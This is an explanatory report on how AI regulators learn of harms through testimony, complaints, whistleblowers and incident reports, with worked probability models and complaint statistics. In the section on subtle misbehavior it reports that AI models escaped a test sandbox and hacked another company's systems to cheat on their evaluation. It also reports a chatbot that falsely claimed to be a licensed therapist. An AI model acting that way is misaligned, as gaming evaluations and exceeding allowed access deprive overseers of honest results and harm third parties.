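# How regulators learn about AI harms they cannot detect themselves

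## What a regulator can see and what it must be told

Public agencies that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) need to know when a system has harmed someone or broken a rule. Sometimes their own staff can find this out by testing the system or reading the company's records. More often, agencies learn of it from someone else, such as a customer who complains, an employee who hands over documents, or a company that files a legally required report. A *channel* is any route by which evidence of an AI harm reaches a regulator. What an agency knows depends heavily on which channels are open and who uses them.

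The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models (the most capable at a given time). The UK's AI Security Institute tests such models but is not a regulator. In the United States, two older agencies are largely responsible for addressing consumer harm from AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) covers lenders and other financial firms.

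### Why an agency often cannot look for itself

The most obvious obstacle is a shortage of people who could examine a model. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to frontier models, and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that uses these powers. Other counts are higher, partly because they include more of the office. Before the powers took effect, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis)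 gives 71 for the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

Several observers think this is too few. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports. Both numbers are judgments made before enforcement began, when the workload was still unknown.

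Britain has more testers but less legislation. The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October. But the institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and it gets early access by collaborating with the companies whose models it tests.

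The American agencies are larger, but they cover far more than AI. The FTC (2026) asked Congress for $426.71 million and 1,183 full-time positions for fiscal 2027, for work ranging from merger cases to fraud. The FTC counted 1,292 staff in 2024 and 1,225 in 2025, and its appropriation for 2026 fell by about a tenth, to $383.6 million. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the increase for expensive lawsuits and for hiring antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals, jobs that do not involve testing AI models.

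The CFPB's position is less secure. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Gives Court New Plan to Fire Half of Remaining Staff* (2026) reported that the bureau had 1,174 employees in fiscal 2026 and asked a court for permission to cut that to 556. The bureau argued that it could not afford its current staff under a new funding cap, which Banking Dive put at $466.8 million for the year. In July an injunction was still blocking the cuts, according to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026). But Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026) found that the bureau's actions on its contracts had temporarily disrupted its consumer complaint work, so an agency can lose some of its ability to learn about harms even if it keeps all its investigators.

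How much a small staff matters depends on the method. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) surveyed five ways for governments to discover algorithmic harms and asked what expertise each one takes:

- Transparency requirements, which oblige a company to disclose facts about its system, need little expertise from the agency. If the wording is loose, companies can pick the statistics that flatter them.
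- Audits in which the regulator analyzes the system directly do not require it to trust the developer. The thorough ones need data scientists and a secure computing environment.
- Regulatory sandboxes, arrangements in which a company and an agency work through a system together during development, can need all of that and more, because the agency may have to host many kinds of software.
- Private assurance firms, which sell monitoring and compliance services, can supply skills that the agency lacks, but they depend on AI developers for their revenue.
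- Complaints and whistleblowers bring information from people who have met the system or built it.

The survey dates from October 2023, before the EU passed the AI Act, and its examples are mostly rankings, credit decisions and online platforms. But the trade-off it describes has held up well. The methods that cost an agency least also make it rely most on what others tell it.

A regulator with enough staff may still lack legal access. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. It spent that year supporting implementation, holding technical dialogues and receiving information from providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August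 2026. A formal request carries more weight than a dialogue, but the company still responds with its own description of its system. To check that description, the office needs either access to the model or somebody else who knows it.

A regulated company knows much more about its system than the regulator does, a problem usually called *information asymmetry*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry: how companies acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and how those models affect people afterwards. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) partly blames trade-secret claims and nondisclosure agreements, which it says companies often use to hide safety flaws. Some of the secrets are surely genuine. But as Brookings points out,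 a company runs less risk of theft if it gives proprietary details to a regulator privately than if it publishes them, so trade secrecy is a better argument against publication than against telling the agency. Nondisclosure agreements may do more damage, because they discourage people who could explain the company's documents from speaking.

Finally, some harms are spread across so many people that each person has little evidence of them. In one case from the Brookings survey, Australia's competition regulator audited the hotel rankings on the travel site Trivago and found that they misled consumers. A traveler who pays somewhat too much for a room has little reason to suspect the rankings. People can detect such harms by comparing notes. Brookings also describes a group of YouTube creators who documented that the platform appeared to remove advertising income from videos with LGBTQ-related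 words in their titles, which a creator with one video could hardly have distinguished from bad luck.

### Visible harm and subtle misbehavior

*Visible harm* is harm that the person affected can notice and connect to an AI system. Meta's chatbot is an example. According to Coventry University, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that permitted the bot to hold "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. A parent who reads such a chat can see that something is wrong and which product produced it, but the reason is much harder to see. Other news outlets had already reported similar behavior, which seemed to be the quirks of a "glitchy" bot until the leaked document showed that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standard. The difference matters a great deal to a regulator because a malfunction and a decision call for different remedies.

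*Subtle misbehavior* is a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions without causing an obvious injury or leaving a victim who knows about it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment. As Stan reported, they exploited an unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on their own evaluation.

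The break-in had a victim, which could in principle have noticed it. If the models had cheated without leaving the test environment, no outsider would have suffered harm, and nobody outside OpenAI would have had anything to report.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the breach. Models that a developer uses only inside the company pose a similar difficulty.

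### Four steps from an event to a usable report

For a harm to reach an agency through other people, four things have to happen. Someone notices the event. That person connects it to an AI system. They report it. And someone at the agency understands the report well enough to act on it. If any step fails, the agency learns nothing, so the chance of success is a product:

P(usable report) = P(notice) × P(connect) × P(report) × P(understand)

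Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. P(report), for instance, is the chance that a person reports an event given that they have noticed it and connected it to an AI system. The expected number of usable reports is the product of these probabilities and the number of people affected.

In an invented example, two systems each affect 100,000 people. One is a billing chatbot that charges customers the wrong amount. The other is a model that quietly slants its advice, for example toward products that earn somebody a commission. All the probabilities in the example are also invented.

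| Step | Billing chatbot | Slanted advice | How many times higher for billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Connect it to an AI system | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Report it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Agency understands the report | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Product | 0.0486 | 0.00015 | 324 |
| Usable reports from 100,000 people | 4,860 | 15 | 324 |

The two groups are equally willing to complain, yet the agency gets 324 times as many usable reports about the billing errors. Most of the gap arises before anyone reaches a complaint form. If the agency made its form so easy that everyone who had connected the slanted advice to the model sent a report, it would have 150 usable reports. If it also trained its staff to understand those reports as well as they understand billing complaints, it would have 450, still less than a tenth of the billing total. Better forms and training would help,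 but they cannot produce reports about what people never noticed.

The model is crude. It treats people as if they acted independently, whereas the YouTube creators raised their chance of noticing by pooling what each had seen. It also assumes that the agency's understanding stays fixed, although the five-hundredth similar complaint is easier to interpret than the first. The model therefore probably overestimates how many reports of slanted advice the agency would understand, because only 50 would arrive, scattered among other complaints, and an official might never read two of them together. Still, 15 reports that an official does understand may be enough to open an investigation, so a low count doesn't show that the agency is unable to act, or that the harm is small.

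The product also shows why one insider can be as useful to a regulator as thousands of customers, and why agencies so rarely hear from one. An engineer who reads the slanted model's logs might be almost certain to notice the problem and trace its cause. But there may be only 20 such engineers. If each independently has a 1% chance of going to the regulator, the probability that none of them does is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

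### The channels, and what to ask of each

Regulators get most of their evidence of AI harms through six channels. In public testimony, people tell an agency what they have experienced or fear, at hearings, at listening sessions or in written consultations. Complaints come from individuals and businesses who believe a particular company has wronged them. Whistleblowers disclose what their company has kept to itself. Companies must by law send incident reports when an AI system causes harm or crosses a legally defined limit. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company or its system against stated criteria. In direct testing, the agency or a public institute runs the system and observes what it does.

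A single regulator may use several reporting channels at once. The AI Office, as Gao describes, has a complaint tool open to any person or company and a confidential one for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. A third lets downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model, object if the model's maker falls short on matters such as technical documentation or cybersecurity. Those businesses may run the same model many thousands of times, so they can spot patterns that no single customer could.

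The channels can be compared by who supplies the evidence, what those people can perceive, and what they gain or lose by speaking. Who supplies the evidence determines how many potential witnesses there are and how they are related to the system. What they can perceive affects whether they notice an event and connect it to an AI system, the steps at which the slanted advice lost nearly all its reports. Incentives can make a report less likely, since an employee may lose a career and a company may be fined. They can also produce false reports, as when a competitor or an aggrieved customer reports something that never happened. The four-step product leaves out false reports because it counts only real events.

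The product also leaves out time, and delay can make evidence less useful even after it has passed every step. By the time an accurate report reaches someone who understands it, the company may have replaced the model, leaving the agency with a good description of a system it can no longer test.

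## Listening sessions, hearings and written consultations

Agencies wait for evidence to arrive through most channels, but they seek out public testimony. Officials choose the subject, set a date and often pick the speakers.

### How an agency gathers testimony

For a hearing or roundtable, staff invite witnesses, who give short prepared remarks and answer questions. A listening session is open to anyone who registers, and each speaker gets a few minutes. In a written consultation, anyone can send comments before the deadline. American agencies call this a request for information if they only want to learn about a subject, and a notice of proposed rulemaking if they have already drafted a rule.

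The agency normally publishes some record, such as a video, a transcript, the comments themselves or a staff summary. If the agency is proposing a binding rule, it has to consider the comments and respond to the significant arguments in them, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. After a roundtable, a listening session or a request for information, the agency can file the record without responding to it.

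Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that even in federal rulemaking, the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both used to answer public comments as federal officials, and they warn that a high total can hide the few comments with information that would improve a rule.

### Creative workers at the FTC

In October 2023 the FTC held an online roundtable on how generative AI was affecting creative work. The twelve participants included actors, illustrators, musicians and writers, but no AI developers. Going by the FTC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Economy Staff Report* (2023), nine spoke for a union, an association or a nonprofit. The other three were a magazine editor, an illustrator and a novelist who had been president of the Authors Guild until that year.

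Some of what they described was already in the news, including AI-generated books on sale under real authors' names. Their accounts of contracts and working practices were less familiar. Some clients had begun to require digital body scans of fashion models, many of whom never saw the terms their management companies had agreed to. A New York voice actor lost a job after several years when the client decided it had enough recordings to synthesize the voice. Other voice actors now had to prove to clients that their recordings were not AI-generated, which FTC staff called a new problem. An agency could test a voice model for months without finding any of this, because the harm comes from what clients do with the model.

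The stories were much weaker as evidence of scale. The Authors Guild's policy director described an unnamed member who had reportedly lost three-quarters of their work because clients switched to AI. FTC staff could not tell from that account how many other writers were in the same position.

The Commission voted to publish the staff report that December. It contains a summary, a collection of quotations and a list of open questions, including how large a total burden artists bear from having to prove their work is their own. It announced no new case or rule, and staff conceded that many of the concerns lay outside the FTC's jurisdiction. But they argued that training a model on protected work without the creator's consent, or selling imitations of that work, may be an unfair practice under existing law. The report gave the agency leads and a possible legal theory, but the agency would still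 have had to collect evidence to bring a case.

### Biometrics at the White House

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and is not a regulator. In October 2021 it issued a request for information on biometric technologies, which use features such as the face or voice to identify people or to try to infer their emotions. It also held two online listening sessions that November. *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information* (Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues, 2022) counts 225 attendees, 53 of whom spoke in two-minute turns. OSTP's *Listening to the American People* puts attendance at "upwards of 300", perhaps because it counts twice anyone who came to both sessions.

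One speaker described ride-share drivers who could not log in to work because facial recognition failed in dim light. Others reported that people had lost unemployment benefits because of biometric errors, and that software for judging emotional states misread people with disabilities or foreign accents. A laboratory can measure how often facial recognition fails in the dark, but it takes someone who knows the drivers to point out that a failure can make them miss a shift.

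Olszewski and colleagues say they took every statement at face value and checked none of them, which left some disagreements unresolved. Many written comments cited tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the best facial recognition algorithms were up to 99.97% accurate, with negligible differences between demographic groups. Other comments cited the same tests to show that the worst algorithms performed much less well on Black, Asian and Native American faces. Both claims can be true, since they concern different algorithms. A regulator would need to know which algorithms police forces and employers were using, and a consultation can't establish that.

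OSTP drew on this material for its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles published in October 2022. According to *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics* (Stewart, Mullins and Greitens, 2025), the blueprint led to President Biden's executive order on AI a year later, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. It is hard to say how much the sessions contributed, because OSTP was also holding expert panels and private meetings and taking public comments by email.

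The White House used the format again in 2023 to learn about software that employers use to monitor workers. 4A's' *White House Engages on Employee Monitoring Technologies* lists officials from the CFPB, the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) among the attendees, so three agencies with enforcement powers heard the same accounts at once. Officials promised to use the written comments for "new policy responses" and to share findings with the public, according to Nextgov's *Biden Administration Examining How Companies Use AI to Surveil Employees* (2023).

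The EEOC, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, had held its own hearing on hiring algorithms that January. Nearly 3,000 people attended, and the panelists included lawyers, advocates, psychologists and computer scientists, according to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Hearing on Employment Discrimination in AI*. SHRM's *EEOC Solicits Recommendations to Curb AI Driven Discrimination* reports that some panelists wanted the agency to make employers audit their hiring software and tell applicants about it. The hearing may have added detail, but it can't have put AI on the agency's agenda, because the EEOC had already published a draft enforcement plan that covered AI earlier that month. In CDIA's *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023), an unofficial transcript, the chair opens by describing the agency's work on the subject since 2016, including listening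 sessions under an initiative that began in 2021.

### Who takes part

The biometrics consultation produced unusually good data on participation. The figures below come from Olszewski and colleagues. Attendees chose their own category when they registered, while the researchers assigned the written comments to sectors, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Group | Attended a session | Spoke | Sent a written comment |
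|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 71 | 10 | 47 |
| Advocacy groups and nonprofits | 54 | 28 | 38 |
| Academia | 31 | 7 | 26 |
| Private citizens or unaffiliated | 25 | 4 | 12 |
| Government | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| Other, including media and unions | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 225 | 53 | 130 |

About half of the advocates who attended also spoke, compared with one in seven attendees from industry. Companies seem to have preferred to listen and then submit written comments. An official who only attended the sessions would have formed a very different impression from one who only read the comments, although neither would have heard much from private citizens.

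Stewart and colleagues, who had sent OSTP a comment, later analyzed all 130 submissions. They classified each commenter, using tax and securities records for the organizations, and used software to measure each comment's length and style. By their count, 13 comments, or 10%, came from private citizens. These were substantially shorter and used less analytic language than comments from companies, academics and advocacy groups.

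Earlier research that Stewart and colleagues review found a similar pattern in binding rules. The 27 most economically significant rules that the Food and Drug Administration had pursued since 2000 drew a median of 100 comments, with a range from 12 to 48,000. A 2003 consultation on growing drugs in genetically modified plants drew 847 comments, about 600 of them copied and pasted from elsewhere. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the public participates, but that organized interests more often than not determine the specifics of a policy.

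That is plausible, but counts of who writes are indirect evidence for it. To find out whose comments change rules, a researcher would have to compare draft and final rules and check which commenters had asked for the changes. Even then, the agency may have been planning a change before anyone asked for it. If officials must answer arguments but can ignore how many people make them, organized groups with lawyers and data analysts have an advantage over individuals describing a bad experience.

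Organized groups can also take part repeatedly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, co-hosted OSTP's expert panels, signed a comment on biometrics and met OSTP privately. It also sent a lawyer to testify at a Colorado public hearing on rules for automated decisions and chatbots. This helps agencies, because a specialist can follow a subject for years. But a ride-share driver is unlikely to attend even one of these events, so officials mostly hear about drivers from other people.

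### Fake and AI-written comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021). About 8.5 million came from a secret campaign for repeal by the largest broadband companies, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. One California college student who opposed repeal apparently submitted another 7.7 million.

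The broadband companies had hired marketing contractors to collect support, and the contractors submitted millions of fraudulent comments. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though it said they had ignored warning signs, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

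Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, written just after these findings came out, that investigators had caught the scheme because it was fairly crude. They said AI could produce large numbers of genuine-looking comments without the repeated text that helps investigators spot fake ones.

It has become difficult to check whether written comments come from the people named on them, as a recent dispute over air pollution shows. In June 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 comments opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that sells "AI-powered" advocacy tools. An agenda item usually draws fewer than half a dozen comments. The agency's cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them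 knew nothing about the comments in their names, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick denies sending any message without consent.

Three out of five is alarming, but the agency can conclude very little from it. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of people who had not approved their comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95% (an exact 95% confidence interval). People who discover that somebody has used their name may also be more likely to reply. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI and whether the comments decided the vote. Insiders told reporters that the comments almost certainly had an influence, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court, and almost 40 local governments opposed them. In March 2026 the Sierra Club, which had supported the fees, announced in *California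 lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that 22 elected officials wanted an investigation of this campaign and a second one.

Comment counts can mislead people about public opinion even without AI or fake comments. Until September 2026, the federal comment site, regulations.gov, asked anyone who attached a file how many people the comment represented, and added the answer to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the true number was just over 164,000.

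Inflated totals should matter least to an agency that follows the law and reads for substance, since 20,000 letters making the same argument give it only one argument to consider. They matter more to elected board members, who have reason to care how many voters are angry. For a regulator trying to learn about AI harms, a few convincing fakes are probably the greater danger. A made-up account of a driver locked out of work would look just like a real one. If staff accept all statements at face value, as they did for the biometrics consultation, nothing in the process would catch it.

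### What testimony can and cannot measure

OSTP said it wanted to learn "the extent and variety" of biometric technologies. Testimony illustrated the variety well but could not show the extent, because nobody knew how many people had used each system without trouble. For example, several speakers cited wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, but calculating the rate of such arrests would require knowing how many searches police had run.

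The organizers of these events can reply that the purpose is to give officials a better list of things to investigate, not to measure harms. FTC staff wrote after the roundtable that working people feel the effects of a new technology as it arrives, but that their voices can get lost in technical and legal debates. The organizers' reply seems right, since an agency can hardly measure a harm it has never heard of. But the list can be biased too. The FTC heard about voice actors partly because they had an association whose president could describe their problems, and workers without one may have problems that are just as bad.

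Listening sessions, hearings and written consultations don't help regulators learn about harms that the victims are unaware of. Several writers at an FTC roundtable knew that a dataset called Books3 contained their books, because the dataset was public and journalists had examined it. The Authors Guild's policy director called this "an anomaly". Developers keep most training data secret, so other writers had no way to find out whether their books had been used.

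Regulators have good reason to invite researchers to testify as well as the people affected. A computer scientist who has compared thousands of hiring decisions may find discrimination that no single applicant could see. But researchers can only testify about systems they can study, which excludes models that developers have never released.

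## Complaint databases

Anyone who thinks a company has wronged them can complain to an agency without waiting for it to hold a hearing. Complaints usually include a date, the company's name and a rough location, so staff can count and compare them.

### How a complaint travels

A customer who complains to the CFPB picks a financial product and a type of problem from menus, names the company and describes what happened. The bureau forwards the complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 if it needs longer. The bureau adds the complaint to a public database, with the kind of response the company gave. It publishes the customer's description only if the customer agrees.

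The FTC stores complaints in the Consumer Sentinel Network rather than trying to settle them individually. Law enforcement agencies can search this database for patterns or for evidence against a particular company. Sentinel also includes complaints from the CFPB, state and local agencies and the private Better Business Bureaus, and the FTC normally keeps them for five years, according to *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018).

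The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects complaints about vehicle defects. Owners identify the car, the part that failed, and any crash, fire or injury. NHTSA publishes the complaints without personal details, and its investigators look for clusters that might justify a recall. In February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that Teslas braked for no apparent reason, it opened an investigation covering about 416,000 cars, more than a thousand for each complaint.

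None of the three systems has a general field for AI. NHTSA comes closest, because its list of components includes driver-assistance features such as forward collision avoidance. At the CFPB, a customer denied a credit card by an algorithm would make the same menu choices as one denied by a loan officer. Staff who want complaints about AI have to search the written accounts. The CFPB was tracking complaints about bank chatbots by 2023 (Inman, 2023), but a search for "chatbot" finds only complaints from customers who knew they were dealing with one and mentioned it.

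Systems for reporting adverse events, such as the side effects of drugs, are more structured than complaint databases. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues explain in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the designers of these systems specify which events people should report and what information to include. A general complaint form leaves most of that to the person complaining. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), many reporting systems focus on fixing individual cases, and nobody deliberately combines the reports to look for wider problems.

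### What people told the FTC about chatbots

In 2025 Gizmodo used a public records request to get a year of FTC complaints about ChatGPT. Its article *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports that there were 93, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. That is one complaint for every 7.5 million users, although many of them live outside the United States and would have no reason to write to the FTC.

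Some of the complaints were about ordinary consumer problems, such as trouble canceling a subscription or scams by fake ChatGPT sites. Others described bad advice. One person's puppy got sick after they followed feeding instructions, and another person burned their skin while cleaning a washing machine. Gizmodo reproduced eight complaints, most of them about delusions or emotional distress. It picked these because they stood out, so they don't show how common such complaints were among the 93.

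A woman in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. A user in Virginia had gone without sleep for over 24 hours, believing that assassins were after them. The Virginia user eventually recognized the story as false, but somebody in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to report it as one, so relatives are important witnesses.

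The complaints vary greatly in their value as evidence. A user in Washington state gave the date, the model, the length of the conversation (57 minutes) and the number of exchanges (71), which would make it easy for the FTC to ask OpenAI for the right log. Two other people relied on apparent confessions in the chatbot's output, such as a statement that its makers had programmed it to deceive users. These are weak evidence of how OpenAI designed the chatbot, because it can produce such statements whether or not they are true. Gizmodo could not verify any of the accounts because the FTC had removed the names.

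Organizations can also file complaints, which may include test results. The Consumer Federation of America complained to the FTC about "therapy" chatbots on Meta's platforms and on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. 404 Media reports that the federation built its own bot on Meta's platform and instructed it not to claim to be a licensed therapist. The bot did so anyway and supplied a fake license number. FTC staff could repeat that test, which they can't do with a user's memory of a conversation. But the test doesn't measure how many people such bots have misled, and the federation's filing counts as a single complaint in a database.

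### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states that sued in October mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight October suits share outside lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

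The harms in these suits closely resemble those in the FTC complaints, including delusions and dangerous medical advice. But complaints to agencies seem to have contributed little to the cases. In its sections on harm to users, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites news stories, academic studies, private lawsuits and tests in which researchers posed as teenagers, but no consumer complaints to agencies. According to the Florida Attorney General, the state also opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of a man who had killed two people at Florida State University.

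Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' October suits draw on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa had asked in April for permission to hire outside lawyers. The Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) cites the novelty of the claims and the work involved as reasons for the request, and does not mention consumer complaints.

Complaints could still have mattered behind the scenes. A letter about hiring lawyers doesn't need to list them, and a state might become suspicious because of complaints it received and then cite stronger evidence in court. The states also had another reason to sue in 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement with states over children's safety.

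The private lawsuits probably mattered more than complaints because they contained far more detail. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, quoted his conversations with ChatGPT at length in their suit, and Florida's lawyers could quote them again. A family that only filled in an FTC form would have given the state a few paragraphs.

### Who complains

People who file complaints may differ from the people who suffered harm, and the difference is hard to measure from complaints alone. If residents of one neighborhood file more complaints than residents of another, they may be more willing to complain, or companies may be treating them worse.

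In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior?* (2016), Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, compared complaint rates across the country and found higher rates in more heavily Black, more educated and more urban communities. Those higher rates could reflect more harm or more willingness to complain. To separate the two, Raval used nine completed fraud cases in which law enforcement had obtained the company's customer records, which amounted to a list of victims. He matched victims and complaints to 28,604 zip codes and compared victim rates with complaint rates.

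One of the companies, Ideal, bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged them without providing any service. In majority-Black zip codes, the number of victims per resident was 162% above the national average, but the number of complaints per resident was only 82% above it. Complaints per victim were therefore about 30% lower in these areas than in the country as a whole (1.82/2.62 ≈ 0.69).

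After adjusting for income, education, age and other factors, Raval estimated that complaints per victim across all nine cases fall by 61% as the share of Black residents rises from 0% to 100%. The fall is 43% for the same increase in the share of Hispanic residents. The effect was statistically significant in six of the nine cases for Black residents and in five for Hispanic residents.

Raval also tested several explanations for the gap. The gap persisted in cases where people had lost thousands of dollars, and for Black areas it was larger than in cases with small losses. That doesn't fit well with victims in minority areas not realizing they had lost money or not knowing where to complain, because the gap should then shrink when the loss is large. Distrust of government doesn't fit well either, because complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private, showed a similar pattern.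 Raval found limited evidence for a broader lack of trust in other people and institutions. That explanation seems plausible, but it rests mainly on general surveys of trust, not on asking victims why they didn't complain.

He suggests giving complaints from majority-Black areas about twice the weight of those from a typical zip code. This correction may not apply to AI, because his data describe neighborhoods rather than individuals and all nine cases are frauds in which people lost money. A regulator would need something like a victim list to calculate weights for chatbots, and usually only the developer has the records to make one.

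The cases also show that a raw complaint count is a poor guide to the number of victims. Complaint rates ranged from 0.35 per 1,000 victims, in a case with losses of $40 to $90, to 144 per 1,000, in a fake business opportunity that cost people about $2,800 each. If all 93 ChatGPT complaints came from real victims, the lower rate would imply about 266,000 victims and the higher one about 650. Neither rate necessarily applies to chatbots, and a regulator with only the complaint count could not choose between them.

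### Complaints written with AI

Many people now use AI to write their complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 687,241 CFPB complaints and estimated that AI had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text by August 2024. The share was 19.9% in areas with fewer college graduates and 17.4% elsewhere, so the tools may be helping people who would otherwise struggle to write a formal complaint.

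Large language models also seem to make complaints more successful. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, ran an AI detector on more than 1.1 million CFPB complaints. For complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief, such as a refund or a correction, in 49.3% of those very likely written by AI and 39.9% of those very likely written by people.

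People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues looked for something that affects AI use but not the company's decision. For each zip code, they used the number of households with internet access and the number of residents who speak a language other than English at home. With this method, they estimated that using AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

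The estimate assumes that companies don't treat these zip codes differently for some other reason. That is hard to prove, but neither fact predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports the assumption. Experiments with 1,010 participants are also consistent with the estimate. Participants playing complaint handlers were more likely to offer relief when AI had made a complaint clearer and more professional without changing its facts.

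Clearer complaints are easier for regulators to understand and act on. But if handlers respond to polish, they may neglect equally serious complaints that are badly written, and regulators' staff could make the same mistake. AI may also change the words used in complaints. The complaint from Washington state contains phrases like "epistemic gaslighting" and ends by describing itself as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote at least part of it. If chatbots tend to describe bad experiences in psychological terms, a count of those terms will rise even if the experiences haven't changed.

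### Finding a signal

No official can read millions of complaints, so analysts use software to sort them. Researchers have used such software on the CFPB database to find common topics, classify complaints and predict how companies will respond, according to *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026). An agency can learn from sorting what people are complaining about, but analysts need a comparison to find out whether one product has an unusual problem.

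A simple one is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which drug safety agencies use to screen reports of side effects. It compares how often a problem appears among complaints about one product with how often it appears among complaints about all the others. In an invented example, an agency has 14,000 complaints about chatbots, 2,000 of them about a single chatbot:

| | Mention delusions | Don't mention delusions | Total |
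|---|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | a = 40 | b = 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other chatbots | c = 60 | d = 11,940 | 12,000 |

PRR = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)) = (40/2,000) / (60/12,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

Delusions are four times as common among complaints about this chatbot as among other complaints. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 5.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The chatbot would easily meet a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which is to look more closely when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and a statistical test suggests the result isn't due to chance.

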